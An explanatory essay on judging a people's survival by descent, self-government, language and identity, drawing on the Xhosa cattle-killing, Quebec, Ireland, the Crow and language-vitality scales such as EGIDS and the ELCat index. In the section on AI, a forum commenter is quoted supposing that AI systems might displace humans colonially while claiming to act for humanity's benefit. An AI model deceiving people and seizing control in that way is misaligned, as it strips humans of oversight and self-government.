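# Language extinction and cultural assimilation as measures of a people's survival

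## What it means to measure a people's survival by its language

A people is a group whose members regard themselves, and whose neighbours usually regard them, as one community with a shared past. Language extinction is the loss of a language's last speakers, though many communities prefer to call such a language "sleeping". Cultural assimilation occurs when members of one group take on the language and customs of another and give up their own. Linguists and historians use both to judge what became of a people after a stronger society overran it. This is difficult to judge because a people can lose its land and rulers and still have millions of living descendants, and it can lose its language without anyone being killed.

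### The dispute over the Xhosa

An exchange on the internet forum LessWrong in February 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Jan Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), an essay about culture that spreads among AI systems and no longer needs living humans to carry it, used the Xhosa of southern Africa as an example of a community that a belief destroyed. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse reported a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, the dead would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved, the survivors had to seek help from the colonists, and, Kulveit wrote, "The community disintegrated." A commenter objected that the Xhosa now number between 9.2 and 9.6 million, are the second-largest ethnic group in South Africa and have "done fine for themselves".

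The figures for the disaster are reasonably reliable. The historian J. B. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, gives the same two numbers. He takes the number of cattle from a colonial official's letter of January 1857, and the number of deaths from a Cape newspaper of March 1858 and an Anglican bishop. Neither number is exact, since both are round estimates by colonial observers and the letter was written four months before the killing ended, but Peires reports that they agree with his own estimates. He adds that about 85 per cent of adult Xhosa men took part and that at least another 40,000 people left home in search of food. Nearly eighty years of resistance to the colony collapsed, and almost all the remaining Xhosa land went to white settlers or to black clients of the Cape government.

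It is more doubtful that a belief did all this. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived by ship in 1853, killed more than 100,000 Xhosa cattle, and Peires regards it as a necessary cause of the movement. The disease struck a society that had already lost several wars and much of its land. According to eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, the historian JJ Klaas holds that the Xhosa killed their cattle to halt the disease and that prophecy alone did not drive them. South African History Online's *cattle killing movement* describes the episode as the last blow in the destruction of the precolonial Xhosa nation. "Last blow" seems about right because it implies that there were earlier ones.

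The commenter's number needs care because South Africa's census has no separate entry for the Xhosa. Its population groups are black African, coloured, Indian/Asian, white and other. The nearest official figure is the number of people who speak isiXhosa, the Xhosa language. In the 2022 census, the statistics agency Stats SA found that 9,786,928 people aged one and over spoke it most often at home. But the Thembu and the Mpondo also speak isiXhosa. In the 1850s they were neighbouring peoples, and some of the starving Xhosa found refuge in their territory. Many of today's speakers must therefore have ancestors who took no part in the cattle-killing, but even a generous deduction for them leaves a people of millions.

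Kulveit and the commenter can both be right, because Kulveit was describing the end of an independent society that held its own land, while the commenter was counting individual people.

### Four measures of survival

At least four different things can be meant by the survival of a people, and each has its own philosophical defence.

Measured by descent, a people survives if it has living biological descendants, whatever they speak, believe or call themselves. The Xhosa easily meet this standard. So does almost any people whose conquerors did not kill them all, because a few children of mixed marriages are enough.

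Measured by self-government, a people survives if it still runs its own affairs through its own institutions, such as a king, a council or courts. A people can fail this measure without anyone dying. In 1856 King Sarhili's independent Xhosaland lay east of the Kei River, but no independent Xhosa state exists today. The apartheid government later created "homelands" called Transkei and Ciskei in the same region, but these are poor evidence of self-government, because Stats SA's *Cultural Dynamics in South Africa* (2025) describes the homelands as areas reserved for the black majority and divided along ethnic lines that the state had designated. Xhosa citizens now vote and hold high office, which is real power, but they hold it as South Africans. Kulveit's remark about the community makes the most sense on this measure.

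By language and custom, a people survives if its language and way of life are still practised and passed on. One can last better than the other. In the Eastern Cape, the province that contains the old Xhosa territory, 81.8 per cent of people spoke isiXhosa at home in 2022, but only 11 per cent gave traditional African religion as their affiliation. The second figure probably understates how much has lasted, because the census records only one main affiliation for each person and so misses mixed beliefs. Peires found such a mixture as early as the 1850s, in prophecies that joined ancestral sacrifice to the Christian resurrection under an expected redeemer, Sifuba-sibanzi, the Broad-Chested One. Kulveit wrote that the belief died with the community. The promise about the cattle did die, but Peires traces the same redeemer through later prophecies well into the twentieth century, and by the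 1980s Xhosa speakers everywhere knew the name as a title for Jesus. It is not obvious whether to call that the survival of a custom or its replacement.

The final measure is self-identification. A people survives by this measure if some individuals consider themselves members and the other members accept them, even if none of them speaks the language or keeps the old customs. The acceptance requirement excludes a stranger who merely claims to belong. The commenter who called the Xhosa an ethnic group of more than nine million was probably using this measure, although the comment could also be read as a claim about descent.

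The Xhosa pass three of these tests and fail the fourth, so there is no single answer to whether they have survived. The results differ for other peoples. Most citizens of the Republic of Ireland speak English at home, yet the country governs itself and nobody doubts that the Irish exist as a people.

### One family over three generations

A language can disappear without any event as visible as a famine. In an invented family in South Africa's Northern Cape, the grandmother, born in the 1930s, grew up speaking Nama, one of the Khoi languages spoken in the region long before Europeans came. She learned Afrikaans as a young woman working on a farm. Her son has always understood her Nama, but his teachers and foreman spoke Afrikaans, and he married a woman who spoke nothing else. He speaks Afrikaans to his children. The only Nama his daughter knows is a greeting, the names of some plants and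 one song.

This family's intergenerational transmission failed, meaning that the children did not fully learn the language at home from the adults who raised them. The son learned only some Nama from his mother, and the granddaughter did not learn it. One family's change of language would matter little to the future of Nama. When most families in a community make the same change over one or more generations, linguists call this language shift.

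Assimilation covers more than language. The granddaughter has taken on another group's language, but she may still keep many of her own group's customs, such as burying her dead as her grandmother did and following the same rules about which relatives she may marry. If she gives those up too and lives as her Afrikaans-speaking neighbours do, she has assimilated almost entirely. She may still call herself Nama, and other Nama may agree.

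Nobody in the story died young, and no official forbade anyone to speak the language, though in many real families an official or a teacher did. By descent the family is flourishing, with more members in each generation, but it has only one fluent speaker left.

A count of speakers shows the loss of a language a generation late. When a Nama-speaking woman's son talks to his children in Afrikaans, the number of Nama speakers in the family stays the same until she dies, perhaps thirty years later. A language that no children are learning, which linguists call moribund, can therefore still look healthy by its number of speakers.

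The usual gradings are therefore based on who speaks the language to whom. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* lists transmission between generations as its first factor and the absolute number of speakers as its second. Tehlikedeki Diller's *UNESCO and Endangered Languages*, a page on a website about endangered languages, sets out the resulting grades. A language is "severely endangered" when grandparents speak it and parents may understand it but do not use it with their children, as in the invented family. Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages*, from the publisher of a widely used catalogue of the world's languages, reports that scholars generally agree that transmission is the key factor in how safe a language is.

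### Why people count languages

Linguists count speakers partly to decide which languages to record first, while somebody can still explain them. Governments need the numbers for schools, courts and broadcasting. Indigenous organisations use them to argue for money and teachers, and some do the counting themselves. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a First Nations-led body in British Columbia, publishes regular reports on how many people speak each of the province's Indigenous languages.

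Much of the appeal of language as a measure is practical, because a census taker can ask everybody the same single question about it, which would not work for manners. Stats SA begins its report on culture with a broad definition that includes food, dress, music, manners and ideas of right and wrong, then sets most of these aside because a census cannot measure them. It keeps language, religion, population group, household composition and marriage. The agency uses language as a proxy for cultural diversity and, when it discusses marriage, for ethnicity.

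The wording of that question still matters a good deal. South African census takers ask which language each person speaks most often in the household. If the invented grandmother lives with her son, the true answer is Afrikaans, and the census does not count her as a Nama speaker even though she speaks Nama. Because the question measures use rather than knowledge, it gives a lower figure than a question about ability would, but use at home is arguably a better guide to whether children will learn a language.

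A second attraction is that a language needs a living community. Descendants can be scattered over a continent and never meet, but people who use a language every day need others to speak it with, usually in the same house and street. A large number of daily speakers is therefore indirect evidence that families and neighbourhoods have held together. In South Africa, for example, the number of isiXhosa speakers rose from roughly 7.3 million in 1996 to almost 9.8 million in 2022, although their share of the population fell from 17.9 to 16.3 per cent. An increase that large would hardly be possible if Xhosa parents were not passing the language on.

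One limit of judging a people's survival by the number of people who speak its language is that a language can spread well beyond the people it is named after, as the earlier example of the Thembu and the Mpondo shows. English is the extreme case, since most of its speakers are not English.

Perhaps the strongest reason for using language as a measure is that it can reveal a loss that a count of descendants cannot. The Khoi and the San lived at the Cape before the Xhosa or the Europeans, and they too came under colonial rule. In 2022 Stats SA found only about 6,000 people nationwide who spoke a Khoi, Nama or San language at home. The agency warns that census takers tend to miss people in small and remote settlements, so the true number may be higher, though it would have to be much higher to change the picture. Many South Africans have Khoi ancestors but speak Afrikaans, so counting by descent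 would give a far larger number. In December 2024 the country's president announced plans to bring these languages into schools.

### Why the question comes up about AI

Kulveit's post and most of the replies were about AI. People who think about advanced AI are interested in colonial contact because it offers recorded cases of a society meeting a more capable power that it could neither defeat nor avoid. One commenter on the post listed ways humans might lose their place to AI systems, including "a dynamic a lot like colonialism", in which the AI systems mostly claim to act for humanity's benefit while the reality is a lot uglier.

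The Cape precedent supports different forecasts depending on how survival is measured. If the measure is descent, the Xhosa went through a terrible famine and then multiplied, so someone reasoning from their case would expect humans to suffer and to go on existing. If the measure is self-government, the forecast for human control over human affairs is bleak, because the Xhosa lost most of their remaining independence within about two years. Language gives no single forecast even for one colony, since isiXhosa now has millions of speakers and the Khoi and San languages have a few thousand. Anyone who draws a lesson from the Cape has to say which of these outcomes would count as survival, and why humans facing AI should expect the fate of the Xhosa and not that of the Khoi.

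## Choosing what has to last for a people to survive

The Xhosa kept their language but lost their state, so whether they survived as a people depends on which of the two had to last. Counting cannot settle that question. Much of the philosophical argument about it comes from Canada, where French speakers and Indigenous peoples both say they want to survive and mean more than staying alive.

### Quebec and its future French speakers

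Quebec is a mostly French-speaking province in a mostly English-speaking country, and its governments have long treated the survival of French culture there as a public good. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defended this aim in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992). He had in mind laws that barred French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools, although English-speaking Canadians could. The laws also required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French and commercial signs to be in French alone. When the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the sign rule, Quebec re-enacted it under a constitutional clause that lets a legislature override the courts for a limited period.

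Taylor argues that such laws need a stronger defence than treating French as a resource, like clean air, that people might want to use. A government could keep French available through libraries and evening classes while every child in the province grew up speaking English. Quebec wants people in the future, especially those not yet born, to want to use French, so its policies "actively seek to create members of the community".

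There is also a practical reason to give language so much weight, which is that its use can show that a whole society still operates in it. In *Rethinking Culture*, the political theorist Alan Patten (2011) points out that a person brought up in Quebec's French-language institutions can find a career, practise a religion, enjoy the theatre and take part in politics without learning English. An Italian speaker in the United States cannot do all that in Italian. The use of French in Quebec is therefore good evidence of such a society. Language use is weaker evidence for a very small people, who may speak their language at home every day even though it doesn't help them get a job.

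In his reply to Taylor's essay in *Multiculturalism* (1994), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects that nobody can preserve a culture the way conservationists preserve a species, by protecting its habitat. A culture lasts only if the people who grew up in it become convinced that it is worth continuing, and a state that guaranteed this result would take away their freedom to refuse. Habermas thinks a tradition can last in a modern society only if later generations are free to criticise it, learn from other traditions or leave it.

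This argument is about what a state may guarantee, so someone can accept all of it and still measure a people's survival by counting speakers of its language. If every Quebecer freely took up English, nobody would have done anything wrong, but French Quebec would still have ended. Still, if the objection is right about choice, a language children speak because the law leaves them no alternative is weaker evidence of a living culture than one they could drop but keep speaking. K. Anthony Appiah, another contributor to the volume, shares the worry about the freedom of future people but adds that children do not begin with values of their own, so adults have to shape them somehow. A school that taught only in English would also be creating members of a community.

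Appiah also imagines paying a group of unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on an island in the South Pacific. The language and customs would continue, but no one in Quebec would feel better about the future. He concludes that the future speakers have to be descendants of the present ones. Quebec's school law suggests otherwise, since it puts immigrants' children into French schools so that they too will become French speakers. Perhaps the problem is that no French Canadians brought the islanders up, and ancestry matters little.

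### The Irish and the Scots

The Irish have survived as a people, though few of them speak Irish every day. Irish was still the everyday language of a large part of the country in 1800. In the 2022 census, about 1.9 million people in the Republic said they could speak it, but only about 72,000 spoke it daily outside the education system. A measure that requires a people to keep its own language would wrongly imply that the Irish ceased to exist during the nineteenth century, even though they founded a state in 1922.

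A defender of the language measure could answer that the modern Irish still have an identity but no longer have a culture of their own. Patten allows for such cases, citing Appiah's view that Americans increasingly identify with ethnic groups that barely exist as distinct cultures. But the Irish still have a distinct culture. Children in Cork grow up with Irish teachers, Irish newspapers, Irish courts and Gaelic football, nearly all of it in English.

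Few Irish people today could follow the poems and stories that many of their ancestors knew by heart in 1750. That is a good reason to record the decline of the Irish language as a serious loss, without calling it the end of the Irish people.

The Scots are a harder case because they never had a single language to lose. Highlanders spoke Gaelic, which fewer than 2 per cent of people in Scotland speak today. Lowlanders spoke Scots, a close relative of English, and well over a million people still say they speak it. Whether the Lowlanders kept their language depends on whether Scots is a language or a dialect of English. People disagree about that, but nobody would say that the existence of the Scottish people depends on the answer. Scotland gave up its parliament in 1707 but kept its own courts, church and schools, which did a lot to keep it a distinct society.

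The Gaelic-speaking Highlanders, considered as a separate people, fared much worse. From the early eighteenth century, a society based in Edinburgh ran schools in the Highlands to spread English and Presbyterian religion, and at first it banned Gaelic in them. Because these schools were Scottish institutions, they would count as evidence of survival in a study of the Scots but as a cause of loss in a study of the Gaels.

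### Change without disappearance

Patten explains why, if a people can outlast its language, we can't instead measure its survival by listing its customs and beliefs and checking how many remain. The members of any sizeable group disagree with one another, so hardly any belief is held by all of them and by nobody else. Counting a person as a member if they hold enough of the listed items doesn't solve the problem, because a high threshold excludes many members and a low one includes people from neighbouring groups. Such a test would also treat a people that reconsidered and changed its beliefs as having died out.

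Living cultures change constantly, and Scheffler (2009), in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, argues that trying to prevent this is a mistake. Immigration, for example, changes both the newcomers and the society that receives them, and neither side has a general right to prevent it. Scheffler does accept a kind of preservation, in which people creatively extend the practices, ideals and traditions they inherited. If he is right, a dance that villagers keep altering for their own weddings may be a healthier tradition than one they perform for tourists exactly as their great-grandparents did, even though a checklist of customs would score the unchanged dance higher.

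Creative extension must have a limit, or replacement would also count as survival. In 1989, the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka tried to set that limit by distinguishing a culture's existence from its character. His example was the Quiet Revolution, the period around 1960 when Quebec's government took over schools and hospitals from the Catholic Church and Quebecers began to abandon much of their old religious way of life. The culture's character changed enormously, but French Quebec obviously still existed. Kymlicka thinks it is right for a culture's character to change through its members' own choices, but he sees a problem when outsiders' choices put the culture's survival at risk.

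Patten complains that Kymlicka never explains how to identify what continues to exist when its character changes, and Kymlicka himself called this a "vexed problem". Quebec is also a complicated example, because French speakers in Ontario and Manitoba had regarded themselves as part of one French Canadian nation, and the new Quebec identity largely left them out. It is harder to say whether that nation survived the 1960s than whether Quebec did.

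### Who brings up the children

Members' choices cannot distinguish cultural change from cultural loss, because families sometimes choose to leave their culture. Patten takes an example from the ecologist John Terborgh. Misael, a Machiguenga man from the Peruvian Amazon, was legendary for his skill with a bow. He moved his family to Boca Manu, a river port of mixed population, because the missionary school in his village was poor and the town had a better one. There he did menial work and had second-class status. Nobody forced him to move, and his children will grow up speaking Spanish. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will vanish in a generation or two.

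Two critics of Terborgh replied that the Machiguenga had always been changing, through contact with the Incas, the Spanish, Protestant missionaries and rubber companies. Terborgh answered that those changes were incremental and this one was fundamental. Patten thinks Terborgh is right about the loss but wrong about the reason, since a culture might survive even a fundamental change, as Quebec's did. Misael's case is different because the Machiguenga will no longer be the ones bringing up his children.

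From this he builds what he calls the social lineage account of culture, which a measurer could apply in four steps.

1. Ask whether a later culture continues an earlier one, which is a weaker relation than being the same culture. The French and the French Canadians of 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, although by then they differed from each other.
2. Identify what shapes the next generation. This includes the family, schools, workplaces, government, the media and the language itself.
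3. Ask who controls each of these. Members of a group control an institution if they hold most of the important positions in it, or if most of the other people taking part have already had some upbringing in the group.
4. If existing members control the upbringing of the new generation, the culture continues, however much its content changes. If they have lost control, transmission has failed, and it makes no difference whether they gave control up or somebody took it.

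On this account, people share a distinct culture when the same influences formed them and did not form others. Patten compares this to how most biologists think of a species, as a separate line of reproduction with no fixed list of traits. Habermas objected to comparing the protection of cultures with the protection of species. His objection does not apply here, because Patten's comparison concerns only how to tell one culture from another.

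On Patten's account, a culture can continue while its language dies out, or end while its language is still spoken. The people of an island might run their own council, schools and radio station, and decide to teach in English so that their children can trade abroad. If hardly any child speaks the old language forty years later, a linguist would call it moribund. By Patten's test the culture continues, because islanders brought up all those children. That might not hold for another forty years, though, because language is itself one of the influences that form people. Once the children follow English films and news, outsiders have a growing part in their upbringing, even though nobody decided they should.

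On a second imaginary island, a foreign mission runs the boarding schools. The missionaries have learned the local language, translated the Bible into it and teach in it, as missionaries elsewhere often have. Every child speaks it well, so a census of speakers would show no threat to this people. But for most of the year, foreign teachers decide what the children read, how they pray and whom they admire. The parents keep some influence during the holidays. On Patten's account, the culture is in danger.

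The third step needs tightening. Patten writes that members control a school if most of its teachers and decision-makers are members "and/or" if a significant number of its pupils come from the group's families. Taken literally, the second condition means the islanders control the mission schools, since all the pupils are islanders. He cannot mean that, because he describes the removal of children to state-run residential schools as a brutal attempt to extinguish a culture. Anyone applying this step would do better to ask first who has authority over the children and treat the make-up of the classroom as secondary.

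Ireland is a more serious difficulty for Patten's test. In the nineteenth century many Irish teachers, often with the parents' approval, punished children for speaking Irish. The government answered to London, but the adults in the schoolroom and at home were Irish, so by Patten's test the chain probably held. That fits the fact that the Irish survived, but it also means that a people can pass the test while its own members remove much of what they had to pass on.

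### When the old actions stop making sense

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher Jonathan Lear gives a different account of what is lost. He begins with a remark by Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, a buffalo-hunting people of the American West. Near the end of his life, in the late 1920s, Plenty Coups said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground and could not be lifted again. Then he added, "After this nothing happened." Lear takes this more literally than the natural reading, which is that an old man was expressing his sadness.

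Taylor explained the argument in a 2007 review for The New York Review of Books. A Crow warrior won honour by counting coups, such as planting a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and defending it to the death. The stick marked a boundary, and a nomadic people that lived by hunting needed its rivals to recognise its boundaries. On the reservation, without hunting or war, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but it could not be a coup, or even a failed attempt at one. Lear compares this with ordering a buffalo burger. A diner can still order one after the last buffalo has died, though the kitchen can't serve it, but in a world without restaurants nobody can order anything, and this was the Crow's situation. War had run through nearly everything they did, including girls' names and prayers, and one Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

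By other measures, the Crow survived better than many peoples. They had descendants, they kept a good deal of land, and for decades parents continued to raise children in the Crow language. A count of speakers in 1920 would have shown a healthy language, even though, on Lear's reading, the Crow had lost the ideas they needed to tell their own story.

Yet Europeans have lost ideas of this kind too. A French nobleman can no longer defend his honour in a duel, but no one thinks the French died out as a result. The review in The New York Review of Books suggests that such losses do less damage in modern societies, where life has many separate parts. A violinist who lost the whole world of classical music could still be a spouse, earn money or belong to a church. A Crow warrior had much less to fall back on, because even being a father had meant teaching his sons to fight. Lear's standard seems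 to fit small societies held together by a single purpose. It would be very hard to turn into a survey question, and his own evidence is the testimony of a few articulate people.

Plenty Coups also moved beyond despair. He had sought a vision in the wilderness, as Crow custom encouraged, and dreamed that the old life would end but that the Crow would survive if they learned by watching others, like the chickadee, a small bird with an established place in Crow tradition. He led them into farming and an alliance with the United States against rival tribes, and he took delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large territories. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, meaning hope for a good that those hoping for it cannot yet describe. Robbins, in *Hope*, objects that Lear plays down the compromises with those in power that this hope required, and the Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought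 such cooperation dishonourable. But the Crow made the change under their own chief and on the authority of a Crow dream, so Taylor's statement in the review that "their culture is gone" seems too strong.

Claudia Card, another American philosopher, argues in *Genocide and Social Death* (2003) that the special evil of genocide is social death, the loss of the relationships, with contemporaries and between generations, that give people an identity and make their lives meaningful. People can be born into this condition, as the children of slaves were, and Card follows the sociologist Orlando Patterson in calling them natally alienated. Mass killing can cause social death, and so can taking children away to raise them in another group. Card points out that taking the children harms their parents' social vitality even if the children settle in.

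The philosopher Laurence Thomas held that the Holocaust did not natally alienate Jews from Judaism, because the religion's central traditions endured. Card replied that it also matters whether individual survivors could keep up their connection to those traditions. Many had lost their entire families and villages, and observing a tradition in any meaningful way takes a family or community. Some children hidden by Christian families learned only later, or never, that they were Jewish. A measure of survival that records only whether Judaism lasted would not show how many survivors still had a living connection to it.

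Social death can also fail as a test of whether a people survived because, as Card accepts, people who pass into another group need not be socially dead. Three generations after a people assimilates, its descendants may have close families, a church and many friends, so none of them need be socially dead even though the people no longer exists. Card's idea is better suited to describing what was done to the victims than to deciding whether their community continued.

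### What speaks for descent and self-government

Descent is too weak a test of a people's survival. A hidden child who never learned that her parents were Jewish was still their descendant, and so are her own children. If every Jewish child in Europe had grown up as she did, a count of descendants would have shown no loss. Descent can also be too strict a test, because peoples take in outsiders. Patten observes that newcomers of varied origins can enter institutions founded by other people's ancestors and be deeply shaped by them. Iceland is an exception, since cultural and biological ancestry nearly coincide there. Counting by blood also has an ugly history. The Nazis hunted down Jews who had converted to Christianity, and even people whose grandparents had converted, whatever they considered themselves.

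One reason to measure a people's survival by descent is that only the living can pass anything on. Descendants who have lost a language can sometimes relearn it from books and recordings, and they have a claim to it that a stranger lacks. Descent is also the measure that depends least on opinions about what is essential to a culture, although tracing ancestry may take a lot of work.

Self-government matters mainly for what a people can do with it. A people that runs its own schools, for example, has at least some control over what its children become. Taylor connects the wish of French Canadians and Indigenous peoples to survive with their demand for autonomy and for laws of their own. Habermas argues that French speakers in Canada would decide important questions differently if they formed a separate legal community.

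The Jews remained a people through most of two thousand years without a state. They ran many of their own schools, courts and charities, so their history is stronger evidence against requiring a state for survival than against requiring institutions. Self-government gives a people the means to keep up a way of life, but it can continue after that way of life has ended. The Crow had a chief, tribal attorneys and land during the years when, according to Plenty Coups, nothing happened.

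### What to write down before counting

Each of these standards has some merit, which makes it easy to choose one after seeing the results. Someone could choose institutions to argue that the Irish survived, or language to argue that English rule destroyed them. Researchers can guard against this by writing down the following before they count anything.

- Which people the count is about, and from what date. The Scots and the Gaels can get different answers in the same valley.
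- What has to last, and whether losing it is enough for a verdict that the people did not survive. Losing a language might count as grave damage and no more.
- How much of it has to last. Ten elderly speakers, one village that still raises its children in the language and a majority of all children are very different thresholds.
- Who may carry it on. The answer might include only descendants, or also adopted children and immigrants. It should also cover a people that splits in two, as the French of 1600 did.
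- Who has to be bringing up the children, and which positions count as control.
- Whether a loss that members chose counts in the same way as one that outsiders forced on them. Misael's children lose the Machiguenga language in either case, so it seems best to count both and to record the cause separately.
- Whether the result describes the people as a whole or the lives of its members.
- When to look. The first imaginary island passes Patten's test after forty years and might fail it after eighty.

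Members of the people should have a large say in these answers, but even they may not foresee what will matter. Brain Pickings' *Radical Hope* (2016) quotes Lear's argument that cultures teach their young the possibilities they already know, and tend to overlook the possibility of their own devastation. A Crow elder in 1850 could have named the buffalo, the land and the language as things that had to last, but he would hardly have thought to add a world in which planting a stick in the ground could be an act of courage.

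## Listing the languages and grading how alive they are

A language survival rate is the number of languages still spoken divided by the baseline, which is the number spoken at the time of contact. Calculating it requires first deciding what counts as one language.

### Where one language ends and another begins

The usual test of whether two people speak the same language is mutual intelligibility, meaning that they can understand each other. *Biocultural Diversity* (Loh and Harmon, 2014), which compares endangered languages with endangered species, uses this test. Speakers of two dialects of a language can still communicate, though less easily.

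But understanding comes in degrees. In a long chain of villages, everyone may understand the people next door while those at the two ends cannot understand each other, so where a linguist divides the chain into languages is fairly arbitrary. Speakers may also disagree with the test. Danes, Norwegians and Swedes can often follow one another but regard their languages as three separate ones. Many Chinese people regard Cantonese and Mandarin as forms of one language, although someone who knows only Mandarin cannot follow a conversation in Cantonese. The Ethnologue catalogue handles such cases with "macrolanguages", groups of closely related languages that people treat as one for some purposes. Its 2009 edition listed 55 of them, including Arabic, Chinese and Kurdish.

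The community's own view deserves a lot of weight in judging whether a people survived, because a shared sense of being one community is part of what makes a people. But only living communities can be consulted, and this can bias the result. Suppose early records of a region show ten languages, five of which still have speakers, a survival rate of 50 per cent. Linguists then work closely with the five living communities and, partly at their request, divide the five languages into nine. The list now has fourteen languages, nine of them living, so the survival rate rises to 64 per cent, though nobody's speech has changed. Grouping dialects together can also hide losses. If a valley had three dialects and two no longer have speakers, a list that treats all three as one language shows no loss.

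Ethnologue listed 6,760 languages in 1992 and 7,299 in 2005, although languages were going out of use throughout that time. Its editors explained that nearly all the recent additions were dialects they had reclassified as languages. To compare editions despite these changes, Harmon and Loh (2010), in *The Index of Linguistic Diversity*, took the 2005 list as fixed and worked backwards. If an older edition divided one of those languages into several, they added the speakers together. If it treated the language as a dialect of a larger one, they discarded the larger language's figure. A survival count also needs one rule for what counts as a separate language, applied to both living and lost languages. If a broad and a narrow rule give very different rates, it is best to publish both rates.

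### Languages that nobody wrote down

Many baselines are partly guesswork because epidemics often arrived before anyone who might have described the local languages. Linguists begin with what is left, such as word lists in explorers' journals, missionaries' prayer books, place names and the memories of descendants and neighbours. Even forty words may show which family a lost language belonged to, and sometimes whether it was distinct from a neighbouring language.

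A name recorded without any words from the language is much weaker evidence that a separate language existed. Travellers often wrote down what a group's neighbours called it, so the same language could enter the records under several names. Ethnologue's editors appear to have removed some entries because the names were alternatives for a language already listed, or referred to ethnic groups rather than languages.

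Where there are no records, researchers can extrapolate from a similar area that has them. For example, a region's wet coastal half might have had 40 recorded languages at contact. The inland half is the same size, but an epidemic killed most of its people before anyone described them, and only 12 of its languages are on record. If languages were as dense inland as on the coast, there would have been 40 there too. But the inland half is drier, and languages tend to cover more ground where the land is less productive, so the true number may have been nearer 25. These two estimates give a baseline of 65 to 80 languages for the whole region. If 20 still have speakers, 25 to 31 per cent have survived.

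Using only the 52 recorded languages would give 38 per cent. That figure is probably too high, since the languages missing from the records tend to be the ones that vanished earliest, although it looks more rigorous because every language counted is documented. Nobody can check the extrapolated baseline, so it should be given as a range, with the assumptions stated so that others can substitute their own.

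### Three scales of vitality

Vitality means how securely a community uses a language and passes it on. In 1991 the American linguist Joshua Fishman published an eight-level scale of how far transmission had broken down. It was influential but rather coarse. Dwyer (2011) points out that the three main varieties of Tibetan appear equal on it, although only Central Tibetan is formally standardised and serves as a common language for Tibetans more widely.

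*Assessing Endangerment* (Lewis and Simons, 2010) expanded Fishman's scale to thirteen levels and matched each level to one of UNESCO's degrees of endangerment. The expanded scale is now known as the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS).

| Level | Label | Situation | UNESCO degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | International | People in many countries use it for a broad range of purposes | Safe |
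| 1 | National | Schools, workplaces, media and government use it nationwide | Safe |
| 2 | Regional | Regional media and government services use it | Safe |
| 3 | Trade | Both insiders and outsiders use it for work in the area | Safe |
| 4 | Educational | Public education teaches people to read and write it | Safe |
| 5 | Written | All generations speak it and part of the community writes it | Safe |
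| 6a | Vigorous | All generations speak it and children learn it first | Safe |
| 6b | Threatened | All generations speak it but only some parents pass it on | Vulnerable |
| 7 | Shifting | Parents can speak it together but do not pass it on | Definitely endangered |
| 8a | Moribund | Only the grandparents' generation actively speaks it | Severely endangered |
| 8b | Nearly extinct | Only grandparents or older people speak it, and they rarely have the chance | Critically endangered |
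| 9 | Dormant | Nobody is proficient, but a community still identifies with it | Extinct |
| 10 | Extinct | Nobody is proficient and no community identifies with it | Extinct |

The distinction between levels 9 and 10 exists because members of ethnic groups wrote to Ethnologue to object when it called their languages extinct. It matters here because a language at level 9 has no fluent speakers, but a people still claims it. UNESCO puts both levels in the same category. Lewis and Simons also provide a parallel set of labels for languages coming back into use.

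UNESCO's panel of experts proposed nine factors for assessing a language's vitality in 2003. Besides transmission and the number of speakers, they cover the proportion of the community that speaks the language, the settings in which people use it, and its use in new settings and media. The others are teaching materials, government policy, the community's attitudes and the quality of the documentation. In its summary of the factors, the Foundation for Endangered Languages warns against using any of them alone. In practice, the degree of endangerment that UNESCO publishes for a language depends mainly on transmission.

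The Catalogue of Endangered Languages, which linguists at two American universities compiled, uses a numerical score called the Language Endangerment Index. Lee and Van Way (2016), in *Assessing levels of endangerment in the Catalogue of Endangered Languages (ELCat)*, built it from four factors: transmission, number of speakers, the trend in that number, and the settings in which people use the language. Each gets a grade from 0 (safe) to 5 (critical), and transmission counts double. With all four grades known, the score is

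(2 × transmission + speakers + trend + settings) ÷ 25.

If a grade is missing, the calculation leaves it out and reduces the divisor to match. A separate certainty figure shows how much of the evidence was available.

### One language on all three scales

A hypothetical language has 400 speakers, all over 50, in a community of 3,000 people spread across a few neighbouring villages. The speakers use it daily with their spouses and friends. Their adult children understand some of it but answer in the national language.

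Lewis and Simons assign a level by asking up to three of five questions. The first is what role the language plays now, and here people use it at home. The next is whether all parents are passing it on, and not all of them are. The last is which generation contains the youngest proficient speakers, meaning people who can use the language for full social interaction in a variety of settings. That is the grandparents' generation, so the language is at level 8a, moribund. The other two questions, about official use and literacy, do not apply. On UNESCO's scale the language is severely endangered, like Nama in the invented South African family.

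On the Catalogue's index, the language scores 4 for transmission, because the grandparents speak it and younger people generally do not. It scores 3 for having between 100 and 999 speakers. It scores 4 for trend, because under half the community speaks it and the losses will speed up as the speakers age. It also scores 4 for settings, because people use it mainly at home, where many households prefer another language. Transmission counts double, so the total is 8 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 19 out of 25, or 76 per cent. Scores from 61 to 80 per cent count as severely endangered, so all three scales agree.

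The three scales agree less well if the 400 speakers have scattered to different cities and seldom meet. The description of level 8b then fits them better than that of 8a, but Lewis and Simons's questions still lead to 8a, because they reserve 8b for languages whose youngest speakers are great-grandparents. The language would now probably be critically endangered on UNESCO's scale. Its score in the Catalogue would rise only to 80 per cent, even with the worst grade for settings, and it would stay in the same category.

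The ratings differ more if the villages still have 400 speakers but every child is learning the language and people use it for everything except official business. The language is then vigorous on EGIDS and safe by UNESCO's measure of transmission. The Catalogue would rate it at 16 per cent and class it as vulnerable, purely because it has few speakers and no official role.

Missing information can also change a language's grade. If we know only that the original language has 400 speakers, its score in the Catalogue is 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent. That puts it one category lower, as "endangered", with 20 per cent certainty. For most languages, the Catalogue's preferred source has supplied only one of the four factors, usually the number of speakers, so the index often leaves out transmission, the factor it was designed to weight most heavily.

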